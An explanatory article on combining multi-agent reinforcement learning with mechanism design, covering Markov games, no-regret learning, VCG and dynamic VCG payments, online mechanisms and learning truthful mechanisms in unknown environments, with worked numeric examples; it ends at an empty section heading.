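# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and mechanism design: what the combination offers and where its formulations fall short

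## Markov games, self-interested learners and mechanisms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies how to set rules and payments so that self-interested parties produce a good collective outcome. Its usual examples are auctions, pollution charges and voting rules. Researchers who study learning agents mostly take the rules as given and work out what the agents will do, while mechanism designers start from the outcome they want and work back to the rules. The two fields overlap when the parties under the rules are learning programs, or when nobody knows enough about the environment to write good rules in advance.

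### One decision-maker, then several

Reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe a single decision-maker. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

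There are two common ways to count the future. An agent with a finite horizon of $m$ steps adds up the next $m$ rewards and ignores the rest. An agent with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, counts every future reward but shrinks the one that lies $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

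*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the example of a corridor with three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle cell has value $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives 0.976, and the left-hand cell has value 0.857. Each value depends on other values, and a learning algorithm solves such equations by repeatedly updating its estimates until they settle. With one agent they always settle, because each full update reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

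A Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a "stochastic game", models several agents at once. The next state depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent has its own reward. There is no longer one number to maximise, so game theorists use a weaker standard, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own value by changing its policy alone. With a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, but with several it guarantees much less. For example, one two-by-two game in the monograph has three equilibria, in which the first agent receives 2, 1 and two-thirds.

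An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Suppose two agents share a well. Extra use raises the user's payoff by 3 and lowers the other agent's by 5. Each cell below gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second restrains | Second overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **First overuses** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent is better off by 3 if it overuses, whatever the other does. So both overuse and end at −2, though each would have ended at 0 if both had shown restraint. Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons.

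### Why each learner faces a moving target

The simplest way to train an agent in a Markov game is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and run a single-agent algorithm. This is sound if the others never change their policies. Garrido-Merchán states that averaging the transitions and rewards over the others' fixed policies gives an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the best response to them.

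In the well example, suppose the second agent follows tit-for-tat, copying the first agent's last action. The first agent then faces an MDP with two states, one for each action its partner may take next. Each overuse gains 3 now and loses 5 one step later, a net gain of $3 - 5\gamma$. The first agent therefore does best to restrain itself if its discount factor is above 0.6 and to overuse the well if it is below. Any standard algorithm would find the optimal policy.

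The reduction fails when the partner is also learning. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent favours paper, the second learns to favour scissors. After many losses to scissors, the first switches to rock, the second responds with paper, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. For each agent, the same action in the same state yields different rewards at different points in training. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) attributes the difference from single-agent learning to this problem, since a single agent need only converge on one fixed optimal strategy. The effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*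 (2026).

Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume a fixed environment, so they don't apply when other agents are also learning. An agent's stored experience also becomes outdated as its opponents change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that learners that ignore these changes may fail to converge outside a few special settings, although they sometimes do well enough in practice. A common remedy is to train each agent with an evaluator that receives every agent's actions. This removes some of the uncertainty about what caused a reward, but the joint behaviour being evaluated still changes during training.

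Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, memoryless learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent adjusts to its own payoffs and the play it observes, without knowing the other agents' payoffs. This holds even if each game has only one equilibrium. Rules with some memory and randomness can partly avoid this limit.

Much of the theory therefore aims at something easier to reach. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight:

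$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)=\max_{a'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a',a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$, and $a^t_{-i}$ is the others' part of it. A learner is no-regret if its average regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$, tends to zero. Many simple algorithms achieve this against any opponents. If every agent uses one, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions under which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action.

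At the well, that guarantee is no comfort. Overuse beats restraint by 3 in every round, whatever the other agent does, so an agent's regret is exactly 3 times the number of rounds in which it held back. For average regret to vanish, restraint has to vanish too. Two no-regret learners end up overusing the well almost all the time, and the total of −4 is the worst in the table. The learning has succeeded by its own measure. (Regret takes the other agent's moves as they happened, so it gives no credit for restraint that might have led to restraint in return.)

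In some games, the harm from selfish learning is bounded. In Pigou's example, drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the traffic is on it. Selfish drivers all pick the second road and spend an hour each, while splitting the traffic evenly would reduce the average to 0.75 hours. The ratio of these times, 4/3, is the price of anarchy, and Garrido-Merchán explains that it also bounds the average travel time under no-regret learning, relative to the optimum. This bound follows from the structure of that type of congestion game, so someone has to check that a game has this structure before relying on the bound.

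### Charging for harm

A payment rule can prevent overuse of the well. If each extra use incurs a charge of 5, overuse brings the user $3 - 5 = -2$ whatever the other agent does, so both restrain themselves and nobody pays. Any charge above 3 would stop these two agents, but a charge equal to the harm also allows uses whose gain exceeds the harm. An agent who stood to gain 7 would pay the 5 and go ahead, and the total would rise by 2. Similarly, a road toll equal to the delay that each driver causes the others makes the second road equivalent to $2x$ hours for each driver. Drivers weigh that against the one-hour road, and half of them take each.

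Such a charge is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) point out in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that it requires an authority that can work out the price of the harm fairly accurately and make agents pay it. The first requirement is hard to meet because often only the agent who suffers the harm knows its size. If the authority asks, that agent has an incentive to say 50. Getting honest answers to such questions is the central problem of mechanism design.

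### Mechanisms and truthful reports

In the standard set-up, described in Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, there are $n$ agents and a set of alternatives. Agent $i$ has a value $v_i(a)$ for each alternative $a$, known only to that agent. A mechanism is a rule, chosen by a designer, that turns the agents' reports into a joint decision $f(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ and a payment $p_i$ for each agent. An agent's utility is its value for the decision minus its payment. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' values, and it excludes payments because they only move money around.

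Two properties matter most. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting. The strong version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, holds whatever the others report:

$$v_i\big(f(v_i,v_{-i})\big)-p_i(v_i,v_{-i})\;\ge\; v_i\big(f(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-p_i(v_i',v_{-i})$$

for every true valuation $v_i$, every false one $v_i'$, and every set of reports $v_{-i}$ from the others. A mechanism is individually rational if no truthful agent is worse off for taking part. In Nisan's definition staying out is worth zero, so a truthful agent's utility must never be negative.

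The strong version is rarely achievable without payments. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only voting rules that nobody can manipulate are dictatorships. Payments can avoid this problem because the designer can use them to make each agent's payoff reflect how its report affects the others.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does this in full generality. It takes its name from three economists who published the main steps in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The designer collects the reports, chooses the alternative $a^*$ with the highest reported welfare, and charges agent $i$

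$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(a^*),$$

where $h_i$ may be any function of the other agents' reports.

The proof that truth is optimal takes a few lines. Fix agent $i$ and whatever the others have reported. If the mechanism chooses alternative $a$, agent $i$ ends up with

$$v_i(a)+\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a)-h_i(v_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the last term. The first two terms add up to total welfare, calculated from agent $i$'s true values and the others' reported values. If agent $i$ reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises this sum, so a false report cannot increase it. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

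In the well example with $h_i = 0$, if both agents report truthfully, the best outcome is that neither overuses, and neither pays anything. If the first agent instead claims that extra use is worth 6 to it, when the true value is 3, reported welfare is highest if it alone overuses ($6 - 5 = 1$). The mechanism allows this and, using only the reports, charges the first agent the 5 that the other agent loses. Because the first agent really gains only 3, lying leaves it with −2.

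In general, though, setting $h_i$ to zero makes the designer hand out large sums. The usual choice is the Clarke pivot rule, which sets $h_i$ to the highest welfare the others could reach if agent $i$'s wishes did not count:

$$p_i=\max_b\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(b)-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a^*)$$

Each agent then pays the loss it causes the others. Payments are never negative, and the mechanism is individually rational if no agent values any alternative negatively.

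That proviso matters at the well, where agents do have negative values. Under the pivot rule, neither agent overuses the well, and each pays 3 because it has prevented a use worth 3 to the other. Both finish at −3. Whether they should refuse to join depends on what happens to those who stay out. Staying out is better if it leaves an agent at zero, but an agent who would otherwise lose 5 from the other's overuse does better by joining.

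The simplest case of the pivot rule is the second-price auction of a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is what the runner-up loses by not getting the item. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 or 12 wins the item for a surplus of 3, while bidding 5 loses it. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. A bidder gains nothing by bidding above or below its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

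With more items, the payments are less obvious. In another example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values item A at 6, a second values item B at 5, and a third wants only the pair, at 9. The first two win. Without the first bidder, the others could have had a total value of 9 instead of 5, so the first pays the difference, 4. By the same calculation, the second pays 3. The seller collects 7, although the third bidder would have paid up to 9.

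VCG maximises welfare but does not guarantee that payments cover costs. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and two citizens value it at 8 and 7. It should be built, since its total value exceeds its cost. Each citizen pays only the part of the cost that the other's value fails to cover, so they pay 3 and 2, which leaves 5 unfunded. Nisan shows that, for a public project, no individually rational and dominant-strategy mechanism that always maximises welfare can recover the cost.

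### Truth on average, and the revelation principle

Economists often settle for a weaker kind of truthfulness. A mechanism is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if each agent does best on average by reporting its values truthfully when the others do too. The average is over the values the others might have, so the definition requires a prior, a probability distribution over everyone's values that all the agents know.

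The first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, shows the difference. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bidder that bids its full value gains nothing, because if it wins, it pays everything the item is worth to it. If the rival bids half its value, a bidder with value $v$ that bids $x$ wins with probability $2x$ and gains $2x(v-x)$ on average, which is largest at $x = v/2$. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. Now suppose the designer changes the rules so that bidders report their values and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. Reporting the truth is now an equilibrium, with the same winner and payments as before, but it is not a dominant strategy. A bidder with value 0.8 that knew its rival had reported 0.2 could report 0.3, still win, and pay 0.15 instead of 0.4.

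The revelation principle generalizes this trick. If any mechanism, however many rounds and messages it involves, produces some outcome in equilibrium, then the same outcome and, on average, the same payments can be produced by a mechanism in which agents report their values and honesty is an equilibrium. The designer of this mechanism plays each agent's original equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Lying would only make the designer play the agent's strategy as though its values were different, and the agent could not gain from that in the original mechanism. The principle holds for dominant strategies and for Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It mainly saves work in proving that no mechanism can reach a goal, since it is enough to rule out the truthful ones. The truthful mechanism may still have other equilibria.

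### What each field lacks alone, and three ways to combine them

The construction requires the designer to know the strategies that the agents would have played, and the agents to know their own values. A learning agent in an unfamiliar environment can at best estimate what an alternative is worth to it, from experience that depends on the mechanism's earlier choices. One-shot VCG also treats the decision as isolated, although today's choice may change the alternatives available tomorrow. Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, argues that mechanisms may struggle in complex, changing environments where behaviour is uncertain, while multi-agent learning with hand-made rewards has no theoretical guarantee that it will converge or cope with new situations. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, attributes the gap to each discipline's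 assumptions. Classical economics assumes a known environment and full rationality, and classical machine learning assumes data unaffected by anyone's incentives.

Researchers have combined the fields in three ways, which differ in who does the learning.

In some work, only the designer learns. The agents know their own preferences and beliefs and respond rationally, while the designer starts out ignorant of the agents or the environment. For example, *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a designer that sets rewards each round for agents whose beliefs it does not initially know, and that must obtain truthful reports at the lowest cost. Learning and incentives depend on each other here, because a designer that sets the wrong rewards early on gets dishonest reports and then learns from them. In most attempts to learn a version of VCG that covers many time steps, the designer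 is also the only learner.

In other work, the rules stay fixed and the agents learn what to report or bid. Ng and colleagues compare this with the first approach and find a trade-off. A designer who learns, and whose mechanism is nearly incentive compatible, can use every agent's rewards and payments, but this seems to require all agents to have the same horizon. Agents that learn separately can use different algorithms and horizons, but each usually sees only its own part of the data.

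In the third approach, both sides learn. Helou gives a compact model, an MDP with one designer (the "principal") and one agent. At each step the designer offers a payment $\tau(a)$ for each action $a$. The agent then acts and receives its own reward plus the payment, while the designer receives a separate reward minus the payment, so the payment cancels out of their total. The designer first estimates which payments influence the agent's actions, then uses them to raise welfare. The average shortfall from the best possible welfare tends to zero, provided the agent keeps its own regret low and explores enough. Other work replaces such conditions with large-scale training, in which a designer program and the agents under it learn together. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) says the attraction is that this approach doesn't have to assume static equilibria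 or strict rationality, but it also says current systems often treat all agents as alike and leave out traits such as risk tolerance. Training both sides together also brings back the moving-target problem in a harder form, because the rules now change while the agents are learning to act under them.

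## Paying agents to report truthfully over time

A designer with a correct model of the environment may still not know what the agents want. The VCG mechanism solves that problem for a single decision. Between 2003 and 2013, economists and computer scientists extended it to sequences of decisions, in which each choice affects what is possible or valuable later.

### Why a separate auction for each decision fails

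Suppose two agents want to use a machine with two time slots. Agent A values slot one at 9 and slot two at 4. Agent B values slot one at 6 and slot two at 8, but slot two is worth only 2 to B if A used slot one, because A's job leaves the machine set up for other work. There are four ways to fill the slots.

| Slot one | Slot two | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 13 | 0 | 13 |
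| A | B | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B | A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | B | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The best plan gives B both slots. But if the designer runs a second-price auction for each slot and asks only what that slot is worth, A wins the first by bidding 9 against B's 6, and the second by bidding 4 against B's 2. A pays 6 and then 2, a total of 8, although B has lost 14. A isn't charged for the remaining 6, which is the amount by which A's job reduced slot two's value to B, from 8 to 2.

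Farsighted bidding doesn't fix this. If A wins slot one, it can expect to win slot two as well, at a price of 2 for a gain of 2, so slot one is worth 11 to A. If B wins slot one, it can expect to win slot two at a price of 4 for a gain of 4, so slot one is worth 10 to B. A still outbids B, and the total is still 13.

### Charging for the effect on the whole plan

The remedy is to apply VCG to whole policies. *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets out this dynamic VCG mechanism for an MDP that runs for $H$ steps from a known starting state. Each agent reports a reward function $\hat r_i$, which gives the agent's value for every action in every state and may differ from the agent's true reward function $r_i$. Only the designer takes actions, so this is not a Markov game, even though there are several reward functions.

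Let $V^\pi(r)$ be the expected total of a reward function $r$ when the designer follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Let $\hat R$ be the sum of all the reported reward functions, and $\hat R_{-i}$ the same sum without agent $i$'s. The designer runs the policy with the highest total reported value,

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\hat R),$$

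and charges agent $i$

$$p_i=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\hat R_{-i})-V^{\hat\pi}(\hat R_{-i}).$$

This is the pivot rule applied to whole policies, and with $H=1$ it is the ordinary version.

On the machine, B now gets both slots. A would have received a value of 13 without B, so B pays 13 and keeps a surplus of 1. A pays nothing. If A exaggerates enough to win both slots, it pays 14 for what it values at 13. A would also lose by exaggerating less to win a single slot, since it would pay 12 for slot one, which it values at 9, or 8 for slot two, which it values at 4.

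The proof that honesty is optimal follows the one for a single decision, with policies in place of alternatives. Fix the others' reports, true or false. If agent $i$'s report leads the designer to run $\hat\pi$, agent $i$'s expected utility is

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= V^{\hat\pi}(r_i)-p_i\\
&= V^{\hat\pi}(r_i)+V^{\hat\pi}(\hat R_{-i})-\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\hat R_{-i})\\
&= V^{\hat\pi}(r_i+\hat R_{-i})-\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\hat R_{-i}).
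\end{aligned}$$

The second line substitutes the formula for the payment, and the third combines two expected totals into one, which is valid because both are taken under the same policy. As in the one-shot proof, agent $i$ cannot influence the last term, and reporting $r_i$ makes the designer maximise the first term, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

For individual rationality, suppose agent $i$ is truthful, and let $\pi_{-i}$ be a policy that is best for the others alone. Then

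$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= \max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(r_i+\hat R_{-i})-V^{\pi_{-i}}(\hat R_{-i})\\
&\ge V^{\pi_{-i}}(r_i+\hat R_{-i})-V^{\pi_{-i}}(\hat R_{-i})\\
&= V^{\pi_{-i}}(r_i)\;\ge\;0.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because a maximum is at least as large as the value at any one policy. In the third line the other agents' totals cancel, leaving what agent $i$ would get from a plan made without regard to it. This amount is non-negative if the agent's rewards are never negative, as Lyu and colleagues assume. The guarantee covers only expected utility, so an agent can still pay for a good plan and lose overall if the outcome is unlucky.

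### Agents who come and go

In this version every agent is present at the start and makes its only report then. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (Parkes and Singh, 2003) instead lets agents arrive and leave. In one of its examples, a coffee house allocates a few wireless channels to its customers. Each customer's arrival time, departure time and value for a connection are private, and the designer knows only the distribution they are drawn from. Each customer makes a single report on arrival. Under the paper's "online VCG" mechanism, the customer pays its reported value for what it receives, minus the amount by which its arrival raised the expected total value. An honest customer's expected gain therefore equals the amount its arrival adds to the expected total value.

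Agents can lie about when they arrive as well as about their value. Suppose the coffee house has one connection to give and must accept or refuse each customer on arrival. An early customer values the connection at 5 and is willing to wait. A second customer will come later and value it at 10 or 0 with equal probability. The designer can serve the early customer for a value of 5 or turn it away for an expected value of 5. The early customer's arrival therefore adds no expected value, and its gain after payment is zero. If it hides until the second customer has come, it gets the connection free half the time, for an expected gain of 2.5.

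The solution is to let the designer postpone the decision. The expected total then rises to 7.5, and the early customer earns its 2.5 by being honest. Parkes and Singh prove that, if the designer has this option, immediate and truthful reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, because the designer assumes when planning that later customers will be honest too. If they won't be, the designer's plan is no longer optimal, and an agent may gain by lying to correct it.

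The designer can expect to at least break even if new arrivals never make the other agents better off. This condition holds when customers compete for channels, but it can fail when agents supply things to one another, and some kinds of trade need a subsidy.

### Private information that keeps changing

Agents need to keep reporting after they arrive if they keep learning things that the designer can't see. A taxi dispatcher, for example, may depend on drivers to report their locations, and a driver might misreport to get more fares. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, use this example to motivate a model in which the designer knows every agent's MDP and starting state but not its later states, so the agents report their current states at every step.

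The simplest way to make agents honest is to pay each one, at every step, the rewards that the others receive according to their reports. Each agent's income then equals the group's total reward, so each wants the designer to find the best joint policy. But with $n$ agents, this costs the designer $n-1$ times the total value. Cavallo and colleagues recover the money by charging agent $i$ a fixed $(1-\gamma)V^*_{-i}(s_0)$ per step, where $V^*_{-i}(s_0)$ is the value the others can expect under the chosen policy from the starting state. The designer calculates this charge before anyone reports, so no report can change it, and on average the charges cancel the payments.

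This charge is lower than the usual VCG charge, which is based on the best value the others could get *without* agent $i$. If the designer knew the starting situation on the machine, B would pay nothing instead of 13, since A's expected value under the chosen plan is zero. The designer can charge less because the agents have no private information at the outset.

Truth-telling is a Markov perfect equilibrium of this "sequential VCG" mechanism. At every step, whatever has happened so far, honesty is an agent's best choice if the others are honest from then on. However, an agent may not always want to keep taking part. In one of the paper's examples, agent 2 earns 0.4 per step, while agent 1 will earn either 0 or 1 per step with equal probability. Agent 2 pays a fixed charge of 0.5 and receives whatever agent 1 earns. If agent 1 turns out to earn 0, agent 2 gets $0.4+0-0.5=-0.1$ at every step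 and would like to leave.

The dynamic pivot mechanism, which Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) introduced in a paper of that name, avoids this by recalculating the harm at every step. Let $\theta_t$ be the reported states at time $t$, $v_j$ agent $j$'s value for the current decision, and $W_{-i}(\theta_t)$ the highest discounted total the others could reach from then on without agent $i$. If $a^*_t$ is the efficient decision, agent $i$ pays

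$$p_{i,t}=W_{-i}(\theta_t)-\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(a^*_t,\theta_{j,t})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_{-i}(\theta_{t+1})\mid a^*_t,\theta_t\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is what the others would get if the designer took the efficient decision now and ignored agent $i$ afterwards. The difference is therefore the harm that agent $i$'s influence on the current decision does to the others, now or later. In the machine example, without discounting, B pays $13-4=9$ for slot one and 4 for slot two. It loses 3 on the first slot and gains 4 on the second, so before each slot it does better to stay than to leave.

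When a decision only delays an alternative, the loss can be much smaller than the alternative's full value. In Bergemann and Välimäki's scheduling example, agents compete to have their tasks done first. If two tasks are worth 10 and 6 and the discount factor is 0.9, a one-off auction would charge the winner 6. The dynamic price is only 0.6, because the second task is postponed by one period, which lowers its value from 6 to 5.4.

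These payments are never negative, so the designer never runs a deficit in any period. If the others report truthfully, each agent does best to do the same, whatever the others' current states. Bergemann and Välimäki call this *periodic* ex post incentive compatibility, because an agent may still learn something later that makes it regret an earlier report. Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, because agents see one another's past reports, and an agent that expected a rival to respond to its honesty with later lies might prefer to lie first. Agents also never want to leave, if the designer would then continue with the best plan for the remaining agents.

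The private state can be an agent's own uncertainty. In another of their examples, bidders compete repeatedly for a licence, and each learns what the licence is worth to it only while holding it. It can be efficient to give the licence to a less familiar bidder with a lower current estimate, because the trial may reveal a high value. With two bidders, the winner pays the other's current expected value. With more, it pays more than any single rival's expected value, because the others could have switched the licence among themselves as they learned. The agents in this model do learn, but they update a prior by Bayes' rule, which the designer can plan for.

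### Keeping the money among the agents

B gets 14 from the machine but pays 13 of it to the designer. If that payment went to A instead, A could report a total value of 13.9 and collect 13.9. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013), Athey and Segal show how to keep all the money among the agents without giving them this incentive to misreport.

The "balanced team" mechanism extends an older idea from one-shot problems, paying each agent the value that the others can expect given its report. Suppose two agents want one item, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one agent reports $x$, the other wins only with a value above $x$, so the other's expected value is $(1-x^2)/2$. The other agent pays the first this amount. An agent with true value $v$ therefore expects $vx+(1-x^2)/2$, minus a payment to the other that it cannot influence. This is largest at $x=v$. With values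 of 0.8 and 0.2, the winner receives 0.18 and pays 0.48, so the loser gets a net 0.30 and the designer gets nothing. The weakness is that honesty is best only on average. A winner that knew its rival's value was 0.2 could report 0.21 and pay almost nothing on net.

Over many periods, an agent may have another reason to lie, because its early report may affect how much it must pay the others later. Athey and Segal remove this incentive by paying each agent only for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected future value. If the agent is honest, the expected change is zero before it reports, whatever the others have done, so the others cannot lower their expected payments by lying. This works if the agents' private information is independent. The mechanism is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible and balances the budget in every period. Bergemann and Välimäki note that the model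 is broader than their own because payoffs may depend on the whole history and agents may take hidden actions. But to guarantee that agents want to stay, Athey and Segal need patient agents and conditions on how private information evolves in the long run.

| Mechanism | What is private | When agents report | When honesty is best | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online VCG (2003) | Arrival, departure, value | Once, on arrival | On average, if others are honest (Bayes-Nash) | No expected deficit if arrivals never help others |
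| Sequential VCG (2006) | Current state | Every step | At every step, if others are honest (Markov perfect) | Zero on average |
| Dynamic pivot (2010) | Current state | Every step | At every step, for any current states of honest others (periodic ex post) | Surplus or zero at every step |
| Balanced team (2013) | New information, hidden actions | Every step | On average, if others are honest (Bayes-Nash) | Exactly zero at every step |

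The choice among these mechanisms depends on which failure the designer can best tolerate. The dynamic pivot mechanism keeps all agents willing to stay but takes money away from them, while the balanced team mechanism leaves the money with the agents, though impatient ones may want to quit.

### What the proofs take for granted

All four mechanisms rely on binding payments. B pays 9 for a slot worth 6 only because it trusts the designer to offer it the next slot for 4. Bergemann and Välimäki argue that the designer needs to commit only to the current period's payments, because a plan that maximises total value at the start still maximises it later. This argument depends on the designer wanting to maximise total value. A designer that wanted revenue could wait until B had used slot one and then raise the price of slot two to nearly 8.

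The designer must also be able to compute the optimal policy. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Cavallo and colleagues use an exception that J. C. Gittins found decades earlier. If the designer serves one agent at a time and the others' states stay fixed meanwhile, it can calculate a score, the Gittins index, for each agent separately and serve the agent with the highest score. In other settings it has to approximate the optimal policy, and Parkes, Yanovsky and Singh (2004), in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, warn that agents may exploit the approximation.

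The payments make agents honest only because the designer has already found the best plan. In the machine example, suppose the designer fills the slots one at a time, giving each to the agent that reports the higher value for it, but still charges the payments from the dynamic VCG formula. B gets nothing if it is honest, but if it claims that slot one is worth 10, it wins both slots, pays 13 and gains 1. Here the lie also raises total value, but such lies are not guaranteed to.

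The agents must also meet two more conditions. First, one agent's private information must not change how much another agent values a decision. Otherwise, an agent could influence its own price through what its report implied about the others' values. Second, the proofs for an unlimited horizon require a common discount factor, because a payment equal to the others' rewards aligns an agent with the group only if it discounts the future as they do. The dynamic pivot payment also depends only on the current reports, which is enough when those reports contain everything relevant about the past.

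The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the designer's model is correct. Suppose the designer doesn't know that A's job affects slot two. It gives slot one to A and slot two to B, expecting a total of $9+8=17$. By the VCG formula, B owes $13-9=4$, but A's job has reduced the slot's value to B to 2, so B loses by taking part even though it reported honestly. If the designer has to learn the model from experience, the payments are harder to estimate than the policy. As Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, each payment depends on the policy that would be best without one of the agents, and the designer never runs that policy.

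## Learning a truthful mechanism in an unknown environment

Suppose the designer in the machine example doesn't initially know what the slots are worth to A and B, or that A's job affects slot two. It fills the two slots repeatedly, resetting the machine after each run, and learns from the rewards that the agents report. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would find the best plan, which gives B both slots for a total of 14. It would stop trying the plan that gives A both slots once it was confident that this was worth less than 14. Whether A's total is 13 or 9 doesn't affect the choice of plan, but it does affect B's payment, which equals what A would have got. If a few unlucky trials left the estimate of A's total at 11, the designer would keep charging B 11 instead of 13. A would no longer be using the machine, so no new data would correct the error.

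### Exploring before charging

Lyu, Meng and colleagues deal with this by separating exploration from charging. In their model, the designer faces $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, each from the same starting state, and the agents report their rewards. The designer doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it can describe each state-action pair by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. This lets the designer use experience in one state to estimate values for similar ones. In a problem as small as the machine, each state-action pair can have its own feature, so the linearity assumption always holds.

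The first phase lasts about $K=T^{2/3}$ episodes, during which the agents pay nothing. The designer records their rewards but ignores them when it chooses actions. Instead it seeks out whatever it knows least about, which it measures with an uncertainty score:

$$u(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{past visits}}\phi\,\phi^{\top}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how cautious the designer is, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the score is $\beta/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$ after $N$ visits, so a hundred times as many visits make it about ten times smaller. The designer uses the score divided by $H$ as its reward and plans to collect as much of it as possible. On the machine, the designer would keep returning to all four ways of filling the slots. This is reward-free exploration,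 which aims to gather enough data to evaluate any policy, including those the designer will never use.

In the second phase, the designer plans with these data by least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of the episode. At step $h$, it looks for the weights $w$ that best predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{\tau}\Big[r^{\tau}_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s^{\tau}_{h+1})-w^{\top}\phi(s^{\tau}_h,a^{\tau}_h)\Big]^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

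The sum runs over the recorded episodes $\tau$. The designer then adds $u$ to the prediction for an optimistic estimate or subtracts it for a pessimistic one, and takes the value of the best action as the value of the state. Each episode of this phase has five steps:

1. Plan optimistically with the sum of all the agents' reported rewards, which gives a policy $\hat\pi$.
2. For each agent $i$, plan again without that agent's rewards. The resulting value, $F_{-i}$, estimates the most that the others could have got.
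3. Evaluate $\hat\pi$ itself on the others' rewards. This value, $G_{-i}$, estimates what they get now.
4. Run $\hat\pi$, collect the reports, and charge each agent $p_i=F_{-i}-G_{-i}$.
5. Add the new episode to the data, or leave the data as they were after exploration.

On the machine, $F_{-B}$ is near 13 and $G_{-B}$ is near 0, so B pays about 13, even though A never uses a slot in this phase.

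The designer can choose to overestimate or underestimate prices. An optimistic $F_{-i}$ and a pessimistic $G_{-i}$ overestimate them, so the agents bear the cost of the designer's ignorance. With the opposite choice, the designer bears it. If the designer knew A's total only to within 1.5, for example, it could charge B anything from 11.5 to 14.5, and at 14.5 B would pay more than the 14 it gets. Lyu, Meng and colleagues therefore prove only *asymptotic* individual rationality: a truthful agent may lose money in some episodes, but its average utility does not stay below zero in the long run.

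### Why prices are slow to learn

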